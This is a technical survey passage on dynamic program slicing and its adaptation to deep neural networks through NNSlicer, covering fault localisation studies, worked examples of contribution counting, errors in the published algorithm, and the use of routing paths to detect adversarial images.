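# Dynamic slicing of deep neural networks for locating faults and explaining decisions

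## What program slicing is and what changes in a neural network

Dynamic slicing is a debugging method that reduces the amount of code a programmer has to search for a mistake. The programmer runs a program, picks a value that came out wrong, and keeps only the statements that affected that value during that run. Since 2020, researchers have tried the same idea on deep neural networks, the layered computations used in image classifiers and language models. A slice of a network is the set of artificial neurons and connections that contributed most to a particular output. Researchers hope these slices will help them locate faults or explain why the network gave that output.

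How far the idea carries over depends on what a slice of an ordinary program is, and on why anyone trusts one.

### Slices of an ordinary program

Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, observed that people debug by starting at the wrong behaviour and working backwards, ignoring unrelated code. He turned this habit into a procedure that a computer can carry out. The following program reads three numbers and prints a sum and a product, using the third number only if it passes a test.

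```
1  read(a, b, c)
2  sum = a + b
3  product = a * b
4  if c > 0:
5      sum = sum + c
6      product = product * c
7  print(sum)
8  print(product)
```

Suppose the printed sum looks wrong. The slicing criterion specifies what the slice is for, and Weiser defined it as a statement paired with the variables to observe there. Here the statement is line 7 and the variable is `sum`. Lines 2 and 5 assign a value to `sum`, so they belong in the slice, and so does line 1, which supplies the numbers they use (a data dependence). Line 5 runs only if the test on line 4 succeeds, so line 4 belongs too (a control dependence). Lines 3, 6 and 8 concern only the product, so they are left out. That leaves lines 1, 2, 4 and 5, and line 7, which prints the sum.

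This is a static slice, meaning it holds for every possible input. Weiser required the slice to be a working program that shows the same values at the criterion as the original whenever the original terminates. He also showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest such slice, since that would require deciding whether two arbitrary pieces of code compute the same function. His algorithm instead traces dependences and keeps any statement that might affect the criterion, so the slice should include every line that matters but may also include some that don't.

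Weiser supported the claim about habits with an experiment. He had 21 experienced programmers debug three programs of 75 to 150 lines each, then showed them fragments of code with the variable names changed. In almost half of the 63 cases, they thought they had seen the slice relevant to the bug. They recognised unbroken blocks of the same programs about as often, and slices unrelated to the bug much less often. Weiser inferred that they had been building the relevant slices in their heads. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measured what the programmers remembered, not whether slicing helped them work faster.

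A static slice covers all possible runs, but debugging usually starts from one failing run. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, proposed slicing that one run instead. If the inputs are a = 2, b = 3 and c = −4, the condition on line 4 is false, so line 5 never executes and the program prints 5, the value computed on line 2. The dynamic slice is lines 1, 2 and 7.

Korel and Laski's criterion consists of the input, an instruction at a particular position in the execution, and a set of variables. The position is needed because an instruction inside a loop may run many times with different values. Recording the run also shows which element of an array each instruction touched, whereas static analysis at the time treated the whole array as a single variable. A dynamic slice can be much smaller than the program. When Korel and Laski ran a 15-instruction sorting program on two numbers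 that were already in order, the dynamic slice for the second number contained only two instructions, the one that reads the array and the one that prints it.

A smaller slice can also omit the fault. Suppose the programmer had meant to write `c != 0` on line 4. The sum should then have been 1, but the dynamic slice leaves out line 4 because the mistake there kept code from running. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) describes two remedies from the slicing literature. A relevant slice adds back the conditions that were evaluated and could have changed the value by going the other way. An approximate dynamic slice keeps the statements in the static slice that ran, which in the example are lines 1, 2, 4 and 7. The approximate slice is easier to compute and includes the mistake on line 4, but it also includes some extra statements.

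### What a slice is worth in debugging

Whether any of this helps to find real bugs is an empirical matter, and Soremekun and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison between dynamic slicing and its main rival. The rival, statistical debugging, ignores dependences. It runs a set of tests, some of which pass and some of which fail, and gives each line a suspiciousness score according to how closely its execution goes along with failure. In Tarantula, the oldest of these formulas, the score is

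$$\frac{f}{f+p}$$

where $f$ is the share of failing tests that execute the line and $p$ is the share of passing tests that do. A line that runs in the only failing test and in one passing test out of five scores 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83.

The study covered 457 bugs in 46 C programs. In 369 cases the program had a single fault, and most of these were real mistakes by students, competitors or professional developers. In the other 88, the researchers had injected several faults. For each method, they measured the share of the code that a person would have to examine before reaching the first faulty statement. Someone using the slice starts at the point of failure and follows the dependences outwards, nearest statements first.

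Slicing did better on single faults. Programmers had to read 21% of the code on average, about 40 lines, compared with 26%, or 51 lines, for the best of 18 statistical formulas. Slicing also reached the fault sooner for 243 of the 369 bugs. (The abstract reports a gap of eight percentage points, but these averages differ by only five.) A combination of the two methods did best. When the programmer looked at the two most suspicious lines first and then switched to the slice, the average fell to 15%.

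The evidence that statistical debugging works better than slicing on programs with multiple faults is weaker than it first appears. Soremekun and colleagues base that conclusion on the share of the code a person need *not* read, where Tarantula, a statistical method, scores 0.827 and slicing scores 0.692. Those averages give equal weight to two collections of programs, one of which contains only 14. Slicing did badly on those 14 and slightly better than Tarantula on the other 74. Averaged over bugs, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.788 and 0.784. It is still reasonable to expect slicing to have trouble with multiple faults because, as the paper notes, a dynamic slice comes from one failing run, while the statistical method pools many.

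Performance on planted faults did not predict performance on real ones. On the collection of single faults that researchers had planted by hand, the best formula required examining 18% of the code and slicing 21%. On the three collections of real bugs, slicing did better, with 18% against 25% for the formula. This matters for neural networks because planted faults are often the only ones whose location is known.

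The study has limits that somewhat favour slicing. It used approximate dynamic slices and left out bugs whose fix only added code, since no existing line is at fault in those cases. Most of the real bugs came from programs averaging fewer than 20 lines, although slicing kept its lead on the larger ones. The case for dynamic slicing is therefore decent but modest, as it saves a programmer perhaps a fifth of the reading on a program with one bug.

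Some of that saving comes from the order in which the programmer reads the slice. A slice is an unordered set of statements, and Cao (2022), in *The improved dynamic slicing for spectrum-based fault localization*, objects that a tester has to go through all of it without knowing which statement to check first. Cao therefore feeds dynamic slices, instead of lists of executed lines, into a suspiciousness formula. On 15 programs, this reduced the code examined by 1% to about 18% relative to the comparison methods. Marking each statement only as in or out of the slice is thus a bit coarse even for ordinary code, and it is close to useless for a neural network.

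### From statements to neurons

In 1981, Weiser's first slicing tool reduced a 380-line program to slices averaging 100 lines. But nearly all its slices of a 15-line routine that multiplied two matrices contained the whole routine, because every statement affected the product. Neural networks present a similar difficulty, since most of their computation is matrix multiplication.

A neuron, in this setting, is a small mathematical operation that takes in one or more numbers and produces one. The number it produces for a given input is its activation. A synapse is a connection that carries one neuron's activation to another neuron, multiplying it by a weight on the way. The commonest kind of neuron adds up what arrives:

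$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i x_i$$

where the $x_i$ are the activations of $k$ earlier neurons and the $w_i$ are the weights. Often a rectifier follows, which replaces a negative result with zero. Neurons sit in layers, each layer taking its input from the one before. In an image classifier the first layer holds the pixel values and the last has one neuron for each category, with the largest activation deciding the answer. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training program adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come out mostly right.

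A network is therefore a kind of program, and we can draw it as a data-flow graph with a node for each neuron and an arrow for each synapse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) took this view in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* when they built NNSlicer, the first tool to slice networks by analysing data flow. Their example is a toy network with two input neurons, layers of three and two neurons, and two output neurons, joined by 16 synapses. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so if we apply the classical rule to one output, tracing backwards reaches everything except the other output neuron and the two synapses leading into it. The static slice has 8 of the 9 neurons and 14 of the 16 synapses. The same rule would discard a similarly small part of ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters that Zhang and colleagues also sliced.

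Applying the rule to a run on one particular input worked for the sum program because the run skipped a branch. This doesn't work for a plain network, which has no branches to skip and in which every neuron computes something for every input. The closest equivalent to a skipped branch is a neuron whose rectifier outputs zero. It passes nothing on, so the slice could leave it out, but every neuron with a non-zero activation would remain, however small its effect.

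Some arithmetic shows what has to replace the rule. Suppose an output neuron computes

$$y = (2 \times 0.9) + (0.01 \times 0.4) + (-1.5 \times 0.8) = 1.8 + 0.004 - 1.2 = 0.604$$

All three synapses affect the output, so the classical rule keeps all three. Removing the second would barely change the output, to 0.6. The third has a large effect in the opposite direction, and removing it would nearly triple the output. Slicing a neural network therefore has to measure how much each synapse affects the output and in which direction. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that an instruction in a program either affects the criterion or is irrelevant to it, while nearly all neurons contribute to varying degrees.

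Their formal definition follows from this. A network is a pair $\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S})$, the set of its neurons and the set of its synapses. The slicing criterion is a pair $C = (I, O)$, where $I$ is a set of inputs of interest and $O$ a set of output neurons of interest. A slice for $C$ is

$$\mathcal{M}_C = (\mathcal{N}_C, \mathcal{S}_C), \qquad \mathcal{N}_C \subset \mathcal{N}, \quad \mathcal{S}_C \subset \mathcal{S}$$

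such that the chosen neurons and synapses contribute significantly, meaning above a threshold fixed in advance, to the value of any output in $O$ for any input in $I$. To ask why a classifier took one photograph for a cat, one would let $I$ contain that photograph and $O$ the "cat" neuron.

Letting $I$ hold many inputs has a precedent in ordinary slicing. In *Union Slices for Program Maintenance*, Beszédes, Faragó and colleagues found static slices too large to be useful and dynamic slices too narrow, since each covers one test case, and proposed taking the union of the dynamic slices from many runs. The rest of the definition departs further from ordinary slicing. It leaves the meaning of "contribute" to whatever method computes the slice, so two methods may return different slices for the same criterion without either being wrong. It also needs a threshold, and there is no natural choice.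 If a thousand synapses each supply a thousandth of an output, a one per cent cut-off excludes all of them, even though together they supply the whole output.

The greatest loss in moving to neural networks is the requirement that a slice work on its own. By definition, Weiser's slice and Korel and Laski's had to reproduce the chosen values when run without the rest of the program. A network slice consists of the parts that score highest on some measure of contribution, and whether those parts can produce the output without the others has to be tested.

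"Slicing" has other meanings in machine learning. It can mean picking out subsets of data on which a model does badly, dividing a network into groups of neurons that can be assembled to suit the available computing power, or training a neural network to predict slices of ordinary code. None of these traces an output back through a network. "Dynamic" also has a second meaning. IRepair (2025), a method for repairing language models, uses it to describe a slice that the training procedure chooses again at each step, though "re-selected" would be clearer.

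### What counts as a fault

Soremekun and colleagues knew where each bug was because someone had already fixed it, and the faulty lines were the ones the fix changed. Faults in a neural network can rarely be located this way. Retraining a network to correct an error may change every weight, and comparing the old and new weights then does not show where the fault was.

A wrong output may originate in the training program, the training data, or a change to the network after training. The training program may have a badly chosen learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights) or a missing layer. These are ordinary software bugs, and a slice of the network can at best pick up their symptoms. If the program is correct but the data is bad, the network may have learned an unwanted pattern, such as recognising cows by the grass they usually stand on. No single weight is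 wrong in such a case. The pattern may be spread over many neurons that also have useful functions, and it is an open question whether it has a location at all. Finally, tampering or a memory error that flips a bit may have corrupted a weight in a sound network after training. A corrupted weight is the closest thing in a network to a faulty line of code, because it has a specific location and restoring the old value repairs it.

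A method that works well on one kind of fault may be useless for another. Corrupted weights are the easiest to study, because a researcher can corrupt a weight deliberately and know exactly where it is, but most of the wrong answers people care about probably come from the data.

### How to test a proposed slice

A network slice carries no guarantee, so researchers have to check it, most directly by testing whether it is sufficient and necessary. A slice is sufficient if it alone reproduces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. Researchers test both by ablation, which means removing part of the network, or replacing its activation with a neutral value, and seeing what changes. They ablate everything outside the slice to test sufficiency, and only the slice to test necessity.

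A group of neurons can have one of these properties without the other. If two groups compute the same thing and the network needs only one of them, each group is sufficient and neither is necessary. The first layer of a classifier is necessary for every decision the classifier makes but sufficient for none. Sufficiency is also easier to achieve with a large slice, since the whole network is trivially sufficient for everything it does, so a sufficiency result means little unless we know how much of the network the slice left out.

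Other tests are less direct. If slices reflect how a network reaches its decisions, they should differ between normal inputs and adversarial ones, which someone has altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. In some cases, instead of running an experiment, a researcher can prove that a reduced network agrees with the full one over a whole range of inputs. A researcher can also plant a fault and see whether the slice contains it, or retrain only the sliced part and see whether the error goes away without new ones appearing elsewhere. A slice offered as an explanation can also be tested by causal intervention, in which a researcher overwrites activations inside the slice with those from another input and checks that the output changes as the explanation predicts.

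## How NNSlicer computes a slice

The definition of a network slice doesn't specify how to measure a contribution. NNSlicer gives each neuron and synapse an integer called the contribution count, which can be positive, negative or zero. The slice contains every neuron and synapse with a nonzero count.

Zhang and colleagues presented NNSlicer at a software engineering conference in November 2020. It computes the counts in three steps, none of which changes the network's weights. Profiling runs the whole training set through the network and records each neuron's average activation. Forward analysis runs the input of interest and records how far each neuron's activation is from its average. Backward analysis starts at the chosen output neuron and works back towards the input. At each neuron it reaches, it adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from the counts of the neurons and synapses that feed that neuron.

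### Profiling and forward analysis

An activation means little on its own. If a neuron outputs 7 for a photograph of a cat, it may be responding to the cat, or it may output about 7 for every photograph. NNSlicer therefore compares the activation with the neuron's average over the training set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\bar{y}^n = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} y^n(\xi) \qquad (1)$$

Here $y^n(\xi)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ for the input $\xi$, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of training inputs. The relative activation is the difference between the two:

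$$\Delta y^n(\xi) = y^n(\xi) - \bar{y}^n \qquad (2)$$

The neuron's relative activation for the cat photograph is +5 if its average is 2, and zero if its average is 7. The averages don't depend on the slicing criterion, so profiling has to run only once per network. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from differential power analysis, an attack on computer chips in which someone measures a chip's power consumption for different inputs. A single measurement reveals almost nothing, but differences between measurements can expose the chip's data and logic.

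The subtraction also distinguishes NNSlicer from its closest predecessor, EffectivePath, by Qiu and colleagues. For each category, EffectivePath collects the neurons and synapses that push the network towards that answer. Zhang and colleagues object that it includes neurons whose activation is large for any input and misses those that push against the answer.

Because NNSlicer compares each neuron's output with its average, it can miss a faulty neuron whose output never changes. Suppose a corrupted weight makes a neuron output 50 for every input, when it should vary between 0 and 3. NNSlicer profiles the corrupted network, so the average is also 50, the relative activation is zero, and the neuron can't enter any slice. Someone who had saved the averages from before the corruption would notice the neuron immediately. But if the network learned its fault during training, there are no averages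 from a fault-free version to compare with.

Convolutional layers need a second kind of averaging. Such a layer slides a small filter over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. NNSlicer treats the whole filter as one neuron, so a layer of 32 filters, each covering a 3-by-3 patch in 16 channels, has 32 neurons with 144 synapses each. The filter produces an activation at each position, and NNSlicer takes the mean of these activations, which discards information about where in the image the filter responded. A filter with an activation of 9 at one position and 0 at eight others gets the same value as one with an activation of 1 at all nine.

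### Backward analysis

NNSlicer traces backwards from the output because a neuron with a large relative activation isn't necessarily relevant to the criterion. A neuron that reacts strongly to cats, for example, may have no influence on the "truck" output, or later neurons may cancel its effect. Slicers for ordinary programs trace backwards in much the same way, but NNSlicer also has to calculate a contribution at every step.

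Take a neuron $n$ that computes a weighted sum of $k$ inputs and already has the count $\text{CONTRIB}_n$. The local contribution of its $i$-th input is

$$\text{contrib}_i = \text{CONTRIB}_n \times \Delta y^n \times w_i \, \Delta x_i \qquad (3)$$

The term $w_i \, \Delta x_i$ is the amount by which input $i$ moved $n$ away from $n$'s average. These amounts add up exactly to $\Delta y^n$, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The product $\Delta y^n \times w_i \, \Delta x_i$ is therefore positive if input $i$ pushed $n$ in the direction $n$ moved, and negative if it pushed the other way. Multiplying by $\text{CONTRIB}_n$ carries the sign back from the output, so if $n$ worked against the output's movement, any input that reinforced $n$ also gets a negative contribution.

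A positive contribution therefore doesn't necessarily raise the output. If the "cat" neuron's output is unusually low for a photograph, the neurons that lowered it get positive contributions.

NNSlicer then updates the counts of the input neuron $n_i$ and of its synapse $s_i$, using only the sign of the local contribution:

$$\text{CONTRIB}_{n_i} \mathrel{+}= \text{sign}(\text{contrib}_i), \qquad \text{CONTRIB}_{s_i} \mathrel{+}= \text{sign}(\text{contrib}_i) \qquad (4)$$

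The sign is +1, −1 or 0. In a fully connected layer, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before, a synapse leads to only one neuron, so it gets one update per input image. A neuron gets an update from every later neuron it feeds.

1. Take the output neurons in the criterion as the targets.
2. For each target, find the neurons and synapses that feed it directly, and compute their local contributions.
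3. Update their counts with the signs.
4. Set the old targets aside, make the feeding neurons with non-zero counts the new targets, and go back to step 2. Stop when there are no targets left.

NNSlicer processes one layer in each round. It traces no further back from a neuron whose count is zero.

A classifier consists mostly of weighted sums, but it also uses other operations. Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small patch with its average or maximum. Batch normalisation rescales activations by subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a spread $\sigma$. Zhang and colleagues give a rule for each of five operations, which they consider enough for most convolutional networks.

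| Operation | Where it occurs | Formula | Local contribution of the $i$-th input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Convolutional and fully connected layers | $y = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i x_i$ | $\text{CONTRIB}_n \times \Delta y \times w_i \, \Delta x_i$ |
| Average | Average pooling | $y = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i$ | $\text{CONTRIB}_n \times \Delta y \times \Delta x_i$ |
| Maximum | Max pooling | $y = \max_{i=1}^{k} x_i$ | $\text{CONTRIB}_n \times \Delta y \times \Delta x_i$ if $x_i = y$, otherwise 0 |
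| Rectifier (ReLU) | After a weighted sum | $y = x$ if $x > 0$, otherwise 0 | $\text{CONTRIB}_n \times \Delta y \times \Delta x$ if $x > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Scaling | Batch normalisation | $y = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$ | $\text{CONTRIB}_n \times \Delta y \times \Delta x$ |

The rules for averages and scaling can omit the factors $1/k$ and $1/\sigma$ because both are positive and leave the sign unchanged.

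The rectifier rule can leave the cause of a change out of the slice. Suppose a rectifier outputs 2 on average, but for the input of interest it receives −1 and outputs 0. Its relative activation is −2, which may well have changed the final answer, so NNSlicer can include the rectifier in the slice. But the rule assigns zero to whatever feeds a rectifier that received a negative number, so the tracing stops there. The slice then shows that the rectifier was off when it would usually be on, but not why. Dynamic slices of ordinary programs can similarly omit a mistake that kept some code from running. The rule for maximums has a similar problem. If an input that usually supplies the maximum drops below another one, only the new maximum gets a contribution, although the drop may be what changed the output.

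The rule for maximums also fits poorly with averaging over positions. It depends on which input equalled the maximum, which can only be identified at a single position because the average of several maximums usually equals none of the averaged inputs. The program must handle positions in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

### A small network where the signs cancel

The following calculation isn't from the paper. It applies the printed formulas to a network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, two intermediate neurons and one output:

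$$h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad o = 2h_1 - h_2$$

Suppose both inputs average 1 over the training set, and the input of interest is (3, 0).

| Neuron | Average | Activation for (3, 0) | Relative activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $h_1$ | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| $o$ | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The output's count starts at 1. NNSlicer normally discards small contributions, but the calculation keeps all of them.

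| Synapse | Local contribution | Update |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1 \to o$ | $1 \times 3 \times (2 \times 3) = 18$ | +1 |
| $h_2 \to o$ | $1 \times 3 \times (-1 \times 3) = -9$ | −1 |
| $x_1 \to h_1$ | $1 \times 3 \times (2 \times 2) = 12$ | +1 |
| $x_1 \to h_2$ | $-1 \times 3 \times (1 \times 2) = -6$ | −1 |
| $x_2 \to h_1$ | $1 \times 3 \times (1 \times -1) = -3$ | −1 |
| $x_2 \to h_2$ | $-1 \times 3 \times (-1 \times -1) = -3$ | −1 |

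Neuron $h_1$ ends with a count of +1 and $h_2$ with −1. Input $x_1$ gets +1 and −1, which sum to zero, so NNSlicer drops it. Input $x_2$ gets −1 twice, so its count is −2 and it stays in the slice.

Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives $o = 3x_1 + 3x_2$, so $x_1$ raised the output by 6 and $x_2$ lowered it by 3. NNSlicer wrongly dropped $x_1$, the input with the larger effect and the only one that raised the output, and kept $x_2$.

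The error arises because $x_1$ affects the output by two routes, adding 8 through $h_1$ and subtracting 2 through $h_2$. Equation 4 reduces these contributions to +1 and −1, which cancel. The next update likewise uses only the sign of the intermediate neuron's count, so a neuron with a count of −50 passes back as much as one with a count of −1.

The damage is limited in this network because all six synapses have non-zero counts and stay in the slice, including the two that lead out of the missing neuron $x_1$. If $x_1$ were an intermediate neuron in a deeper network, its zero would end the tracing there, and the slice would also lose every earlier neuron and synapse that acted only through $x_1$.

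Zhang and colleagues don't report how many counts cancel, so it is hard to say how often this happens in a real network. If the signs were random, like coin tosses, a neuron that fed 100 others would end on exactly zero about 8% of the time. Real signs are probably less random, since a neuron that matters a lot to a decision may push the same way along most of its routes.

### Why NNSlicer keeps only the signs

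Zhang and colleagues say they discard the sizes because local contributions from different operations may be on different scales. If we carried the full numbers back through the small network instead of the signs, $x_1$ would get $18 \times 3 \times 4 = 216$ through $h_1$ and $-9 \times 3 \times 2 = -54$ through $h_2$, or 162 in total, and $x_2$ would get a total of −81. Both inputs would stay in the slice with the right signs. But the largest contribution would grow from 18 to 216 in a single layer, and over 18 layers it could easily become too large to be useful or shrink to almost nothing.

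The totals 162 and −81 are also in the right proportion, two to one, but only because $h_1$ and $h_2$ happened to move by the same amount, 3. Equation 3 uses the relative activation of an intermediate neuron twice, once when NNSlicer reaches the neuron and once when it moves on from it, so it weights each route by the square of that activation. If $h_2$ had moved ten times as far as $h_1$, its route would have counted a hundred times too much relative to the other.

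Dividing by $\Delta y^n$ instead of multiplying by it would avoid this. Each input would then get its share of the neuron's movement, $w_i \, \Delta x_i / \Delta y^n$. In the small network, the shares are 2 for $h_1$ and −1 for $h_2$, which lead to shares of 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Multiplying the shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the output's movement of 3 gives the correct values, +6 and −3. But division fails when a neuron stays close to its average, because $\Delta y^n$ is then nearly zero and the shares become enormous.

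Keeping only the signs avoids both difficulties but has a serious drawback. A contribution count is the number of routes that helped minus the number that hindered, so a strong route counts no more than a weak one.

### Leaving out small contributions

Size does matter at one point in the method. Every neuron with a non-zero count gives NNSlicer more to trace, and a long list of negligible contributions could outweigh a few important ones. Before updating the counts, NNSlicer therefore discards the weakest inputs of each neuron. It sorts them by the size of their local contribution, smallest first, and finds the largest number $j$ such that

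$$\left| \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{j} w_i \, \Delta x_i}{y} \right| < \theta$$

The first $j$ inputs then get no update from this neuron. The threshold θ is the largest change, as a fraction of the neuron's activation, that leaving inputs out may cause. A higher θ generally gives a smaller slice, and the user can choose θ to suit the application.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4, its five inputs moved it by 0.04, −0.08, 1.5, −1.6 and 3.0, and θ is 0.05. Leaving out the first two inputs changes the activation by 1%, which is within the 5% limit. Leaving out the first three changes it by 36.5%, which exceeds the limit. But leaving out the first four changes it by only 3.5%, because 1.5 and −1.6 nearly cancel. The largest acceptable $j$ is 4, so NNSlicer keeps only the last input.

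That makes sense if the aim is a smaller network that computes nearly the same thing. It is less suitable for finding a fault, because this neuron's part of the slice omits two strong effects, and either might be the mistake.

No value of θ repairs the error in the small network above. Up to a θ of one sixth, the test excludes nothing. Between one sixth and one third, it removes the weak link from $x_2$ to $h_1$, which leaves $x_1$ at zero and $x_2$ at −1. Above one third, it excludes everything, because the output changed by only a third of its activation.

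Zhang and colleagues say that a slice can make predictions without retraining because the excluded contributions have so little influence. The test doesn't quite establish this. Its sum runs over relative activations, so leaving out a term amounts to holding that input at its average, not deleting it. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 for every image and feeds a synapse with a weight of 2, its relative activation is always zero. Its contribution can therefore be excluded without changing the sum, but deleting the synapse would subtract 20 from the next neuron's input. The test also looks at one neuron at a time and doesn't limit how much small errors can build up from layer to layer. The paper's pruning experiments provide more direct, though partial, evidence.

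### Several inputs and several outputs

When the criterion contains multiple inputs, NNSlicer computes the counts for each input separately and adds them up. A synapse that gets +1 for 900 photographs of cats and −1 for another 100 ends with a count of 800.

With that many inputs, few counts are likely to be exactly zero, so a slice made of every part with a non-zero count could include nearly the whole network. The user can instead fix the size of the slice and keep the parts whose counts are largest in absolute value. For their pruning experiments, Zhang and colleagues rank the synapses within each layer by absolute count and remove a set proportion of the lowest-ranked.

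Adding up the counts doesn't match the formal definition of a slice, which includes everything that contributes significantly to any chosen output for any chosen input. If a synapse gets +1 for half the photographs and −1 for the other half, its total is zero, even though it contributed significantly for every photograph. Taking the union of dynamic slices, as researchers have done for ordinary programs, avoids this cancellation. Counts can also cancel between outputs. If the criterion contains both "cat" and "dog", a neuron that raised one output and lowered the other may have a total of zero.

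For debugging, it is probably safer to slice one wrong answer at a time and compare the slices afterwards.

### Errors in the published description

Anyone who implements NNSlicer from the paper has to give the outputs in the criterion a nonzero starting count, and 1 is the natural choice. The printed algorithm starts every count at 0, but Equation 3 multiplies by the count of the neuron that NNSlicer is tracing from. An output with a count of 0 would therefore pass 0 to every neuron behind it, and the slice would always be empty.

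The other correction is to the test involving θ, where the paper sums over all $k$ inputs instead of the $j$ that NNSlicer might exclude. The sum over all inputs is $\Delta y^n$ regardless of $j$, so the printed test would exclude either every input or none. The version above sums over only the excluded inputs, as the paper's surrounding text describes.

The slides from Zhang and colleagues' talk seem to use a different test, in which the remaining inputs must add up to more than θ times the full sum. A higher θ then gives a larger slice, so readers need to know which test was used to interpret a value of θ.

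The paper's explanation of equation 3 also contains a small mistake. A positive $w_i \, \Delta x_i$ is described as making a neuron that is below its average more negative, when it actually makes the neuron less negative. The formula itself correctly gives such an input a contribution opposite in sign to the neuron's count.

These errors are small and don't cast doubt on the experiments, which presumably ran on a working program. Zhang and colleagues had not posted a corrected preprint by July 2025. The program's code would show how they handled the starting value, θ and the positions in convolutional layers. They promised in the paper to release the program, and Zhang has listed code for it on a personal homepage. The worked example uses the printed formulas with the outputs starting at 1, so it shows a weakness in the published method that may not be in the program.

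### What it costs

Slicing is slow compared with running the network. On a server with two graphics cards and two 16-core processors, slicing one input took about 4 seconds on LeNet, a small early image classifier, 39 seconds on ResNet10 and 553 seconds on ResNet18. Processing inputs in batches is much faster because each input is independent of the others. The graphics cards can run the forward analysis on many inputs at once, and the processors can then trace small groups of them in parallel.

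| Network | Parameters | One input on its own | Each input in a batch | 10,000 inputs in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42,784 | 3.5 s | 0.6 s | 1.7 hours |
| ResNet10 | 300,000 | 39.0 s | 3.4 s | 9.4 hours |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 552.6 s | 41.2 s | 4.8 days |

The last column is the time per input multiplied by 10,000, the number of normal images Zhang and colleagues sliced to train their detector of adversarial inputs, though they did so only on ResNet10. For ResNet18 in batches, their text gives 45.2 seconds per input, but the times they list for the separate steps add up to 41.2 seconds. With either figure, 10,000 inputs would take about five days in batches, compared with 64 days one at a time.

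Backward analysis takes nearly all of this time, 98% on ResNet18. The figures exclude profiling, which takes as long per training image as forward analysis. At 0.8 seconds per image, profiling a training set of 50,000 images would take about 11 hours, but it only has to be done once.

Zhang and colleagues consider the time slicing takes acceptable, since companies spend weeks training a model on large clusters. That seems reasonable for debugging, where a programmer with one wrong answer to explain can wait nine minutes. It is less convincing for a detector in daily use, which would have to slice every new image before giving a result. Slicing time grows more slowly than the size of the network. ResNet18 has about 37 times as many parameters as ResNet10 and takes 14 times as long for a single input. But ResNet18 was the largest model they tested, and its 11 million parameters were already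 modest in 2020, when they cited a language model with 110 million.

### Limits that the paper acknowledges

The five rules cover only convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues expect that recurrent networks, which process sequences one element at a time, and graph networks would be easy to support by adding a rule for each new operation. This may be optimistic, particularly for today's language models, because their attention layers multiply activations by one another instead of by fixed weights.

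In all of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the criterion consists of output neurons. Slicing for an intermediate neuron would be like slicing an ordinary program for a variable at any line. Nothing in the algorithm seems to prevent this, since the tracing could start with a count of 1 at any neuron. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might allow more detailed debugging, but they didn't try it.

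They also suggest borrowing other forms of slicing. A static slice of a network could be much faster to compute, since it wouldn't require a separate trace for each image. Conditioned slicing, which covers all inputs that meet some condition, might reveal the lighting or camera angles at which a classifier is most fragile. Later researchers have mostly applied the idea to network maintenance. *NeuSemSlice* (2024), for example, identifies a network's critical neurons and preserves them when restructuring the network. It retrains the critical neurons to adapt the network and the other neurons to extend it.

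In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues use NNSlicer to detect adversarial inputs, prune a network and protect it from theft, but not for debugging, the purpose for which Weiser proposed slicing. They leave open how NNSlicer could help to debug a model or diagnose fragile weights. They suggest finding the neurons or synapses that are critical for errors, then masking them or adjusting their values to see whether the model becomes more accurate.

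## Can slices tell normal decisions from adversarial ones?

If slices reflect how a network reaches its answers, the slice for a wrong answer should look unusual. Adversarial images are convenient for testing this because each has a nearly identical normal version that the network classifies correctly, so researchers can produce thousands of matched pairs.

Zhang and colleagues built a detector based on this idea, but two other groups had already detected adversarial images using paths through a network, which are closely related to slices.

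### Critical data routing paths

In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for the parts of a classifier that are needed for one particular image. They worked with channels, the outputs of the individual filters in a layer. Each channel gets a gate, a number that multiplies everything the channel outputs. A gate of 0 switches the channel off, a gate of 1 leaves it alone, and a larger gate strengthens it. The network's own weights stay fixed while a training procedure adjusts the gates for that single image $x$, trying to minimise

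$$L\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the full network's list of category probabilities, $f(x;\Lambda)$ is the list it gives with the gates in place, and $L$ measures the mismatch between them. The second term adds up the gates $\lambda_k$, so a gate tends to stay open only if closing it would disturb the prediction. The constant $\gamma$, set to 0.05, balances the two terms. All gates start at 1. The method adjusts them over 30 rounds and keeps the best set that still gives the full network's top answer. On VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, about 13.5% of the channels remained in the path on average.

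The full list of gate values is called the critical data routing path. It describes channels that can produce the answer, although the full network may have used others.

Wang and colleagues then compared the path of an adversarial image with that of the original. When an attack made the network classify a tabby cat as a car wheel, the two paths were similar in the early layers. In the later layers, the adversarial path diverged from the original and came to resemble the paths of the car wheel category. When the wrong answer was "tiger cat", the paths hardly diverged.

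That is a serious limitation, because when an attacker will accept any wrong answer, the result is usually a category similar to the original. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their detector only on targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong answer beforehand. They assigned the targets at random from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so most targets were probably quite unlike the original.

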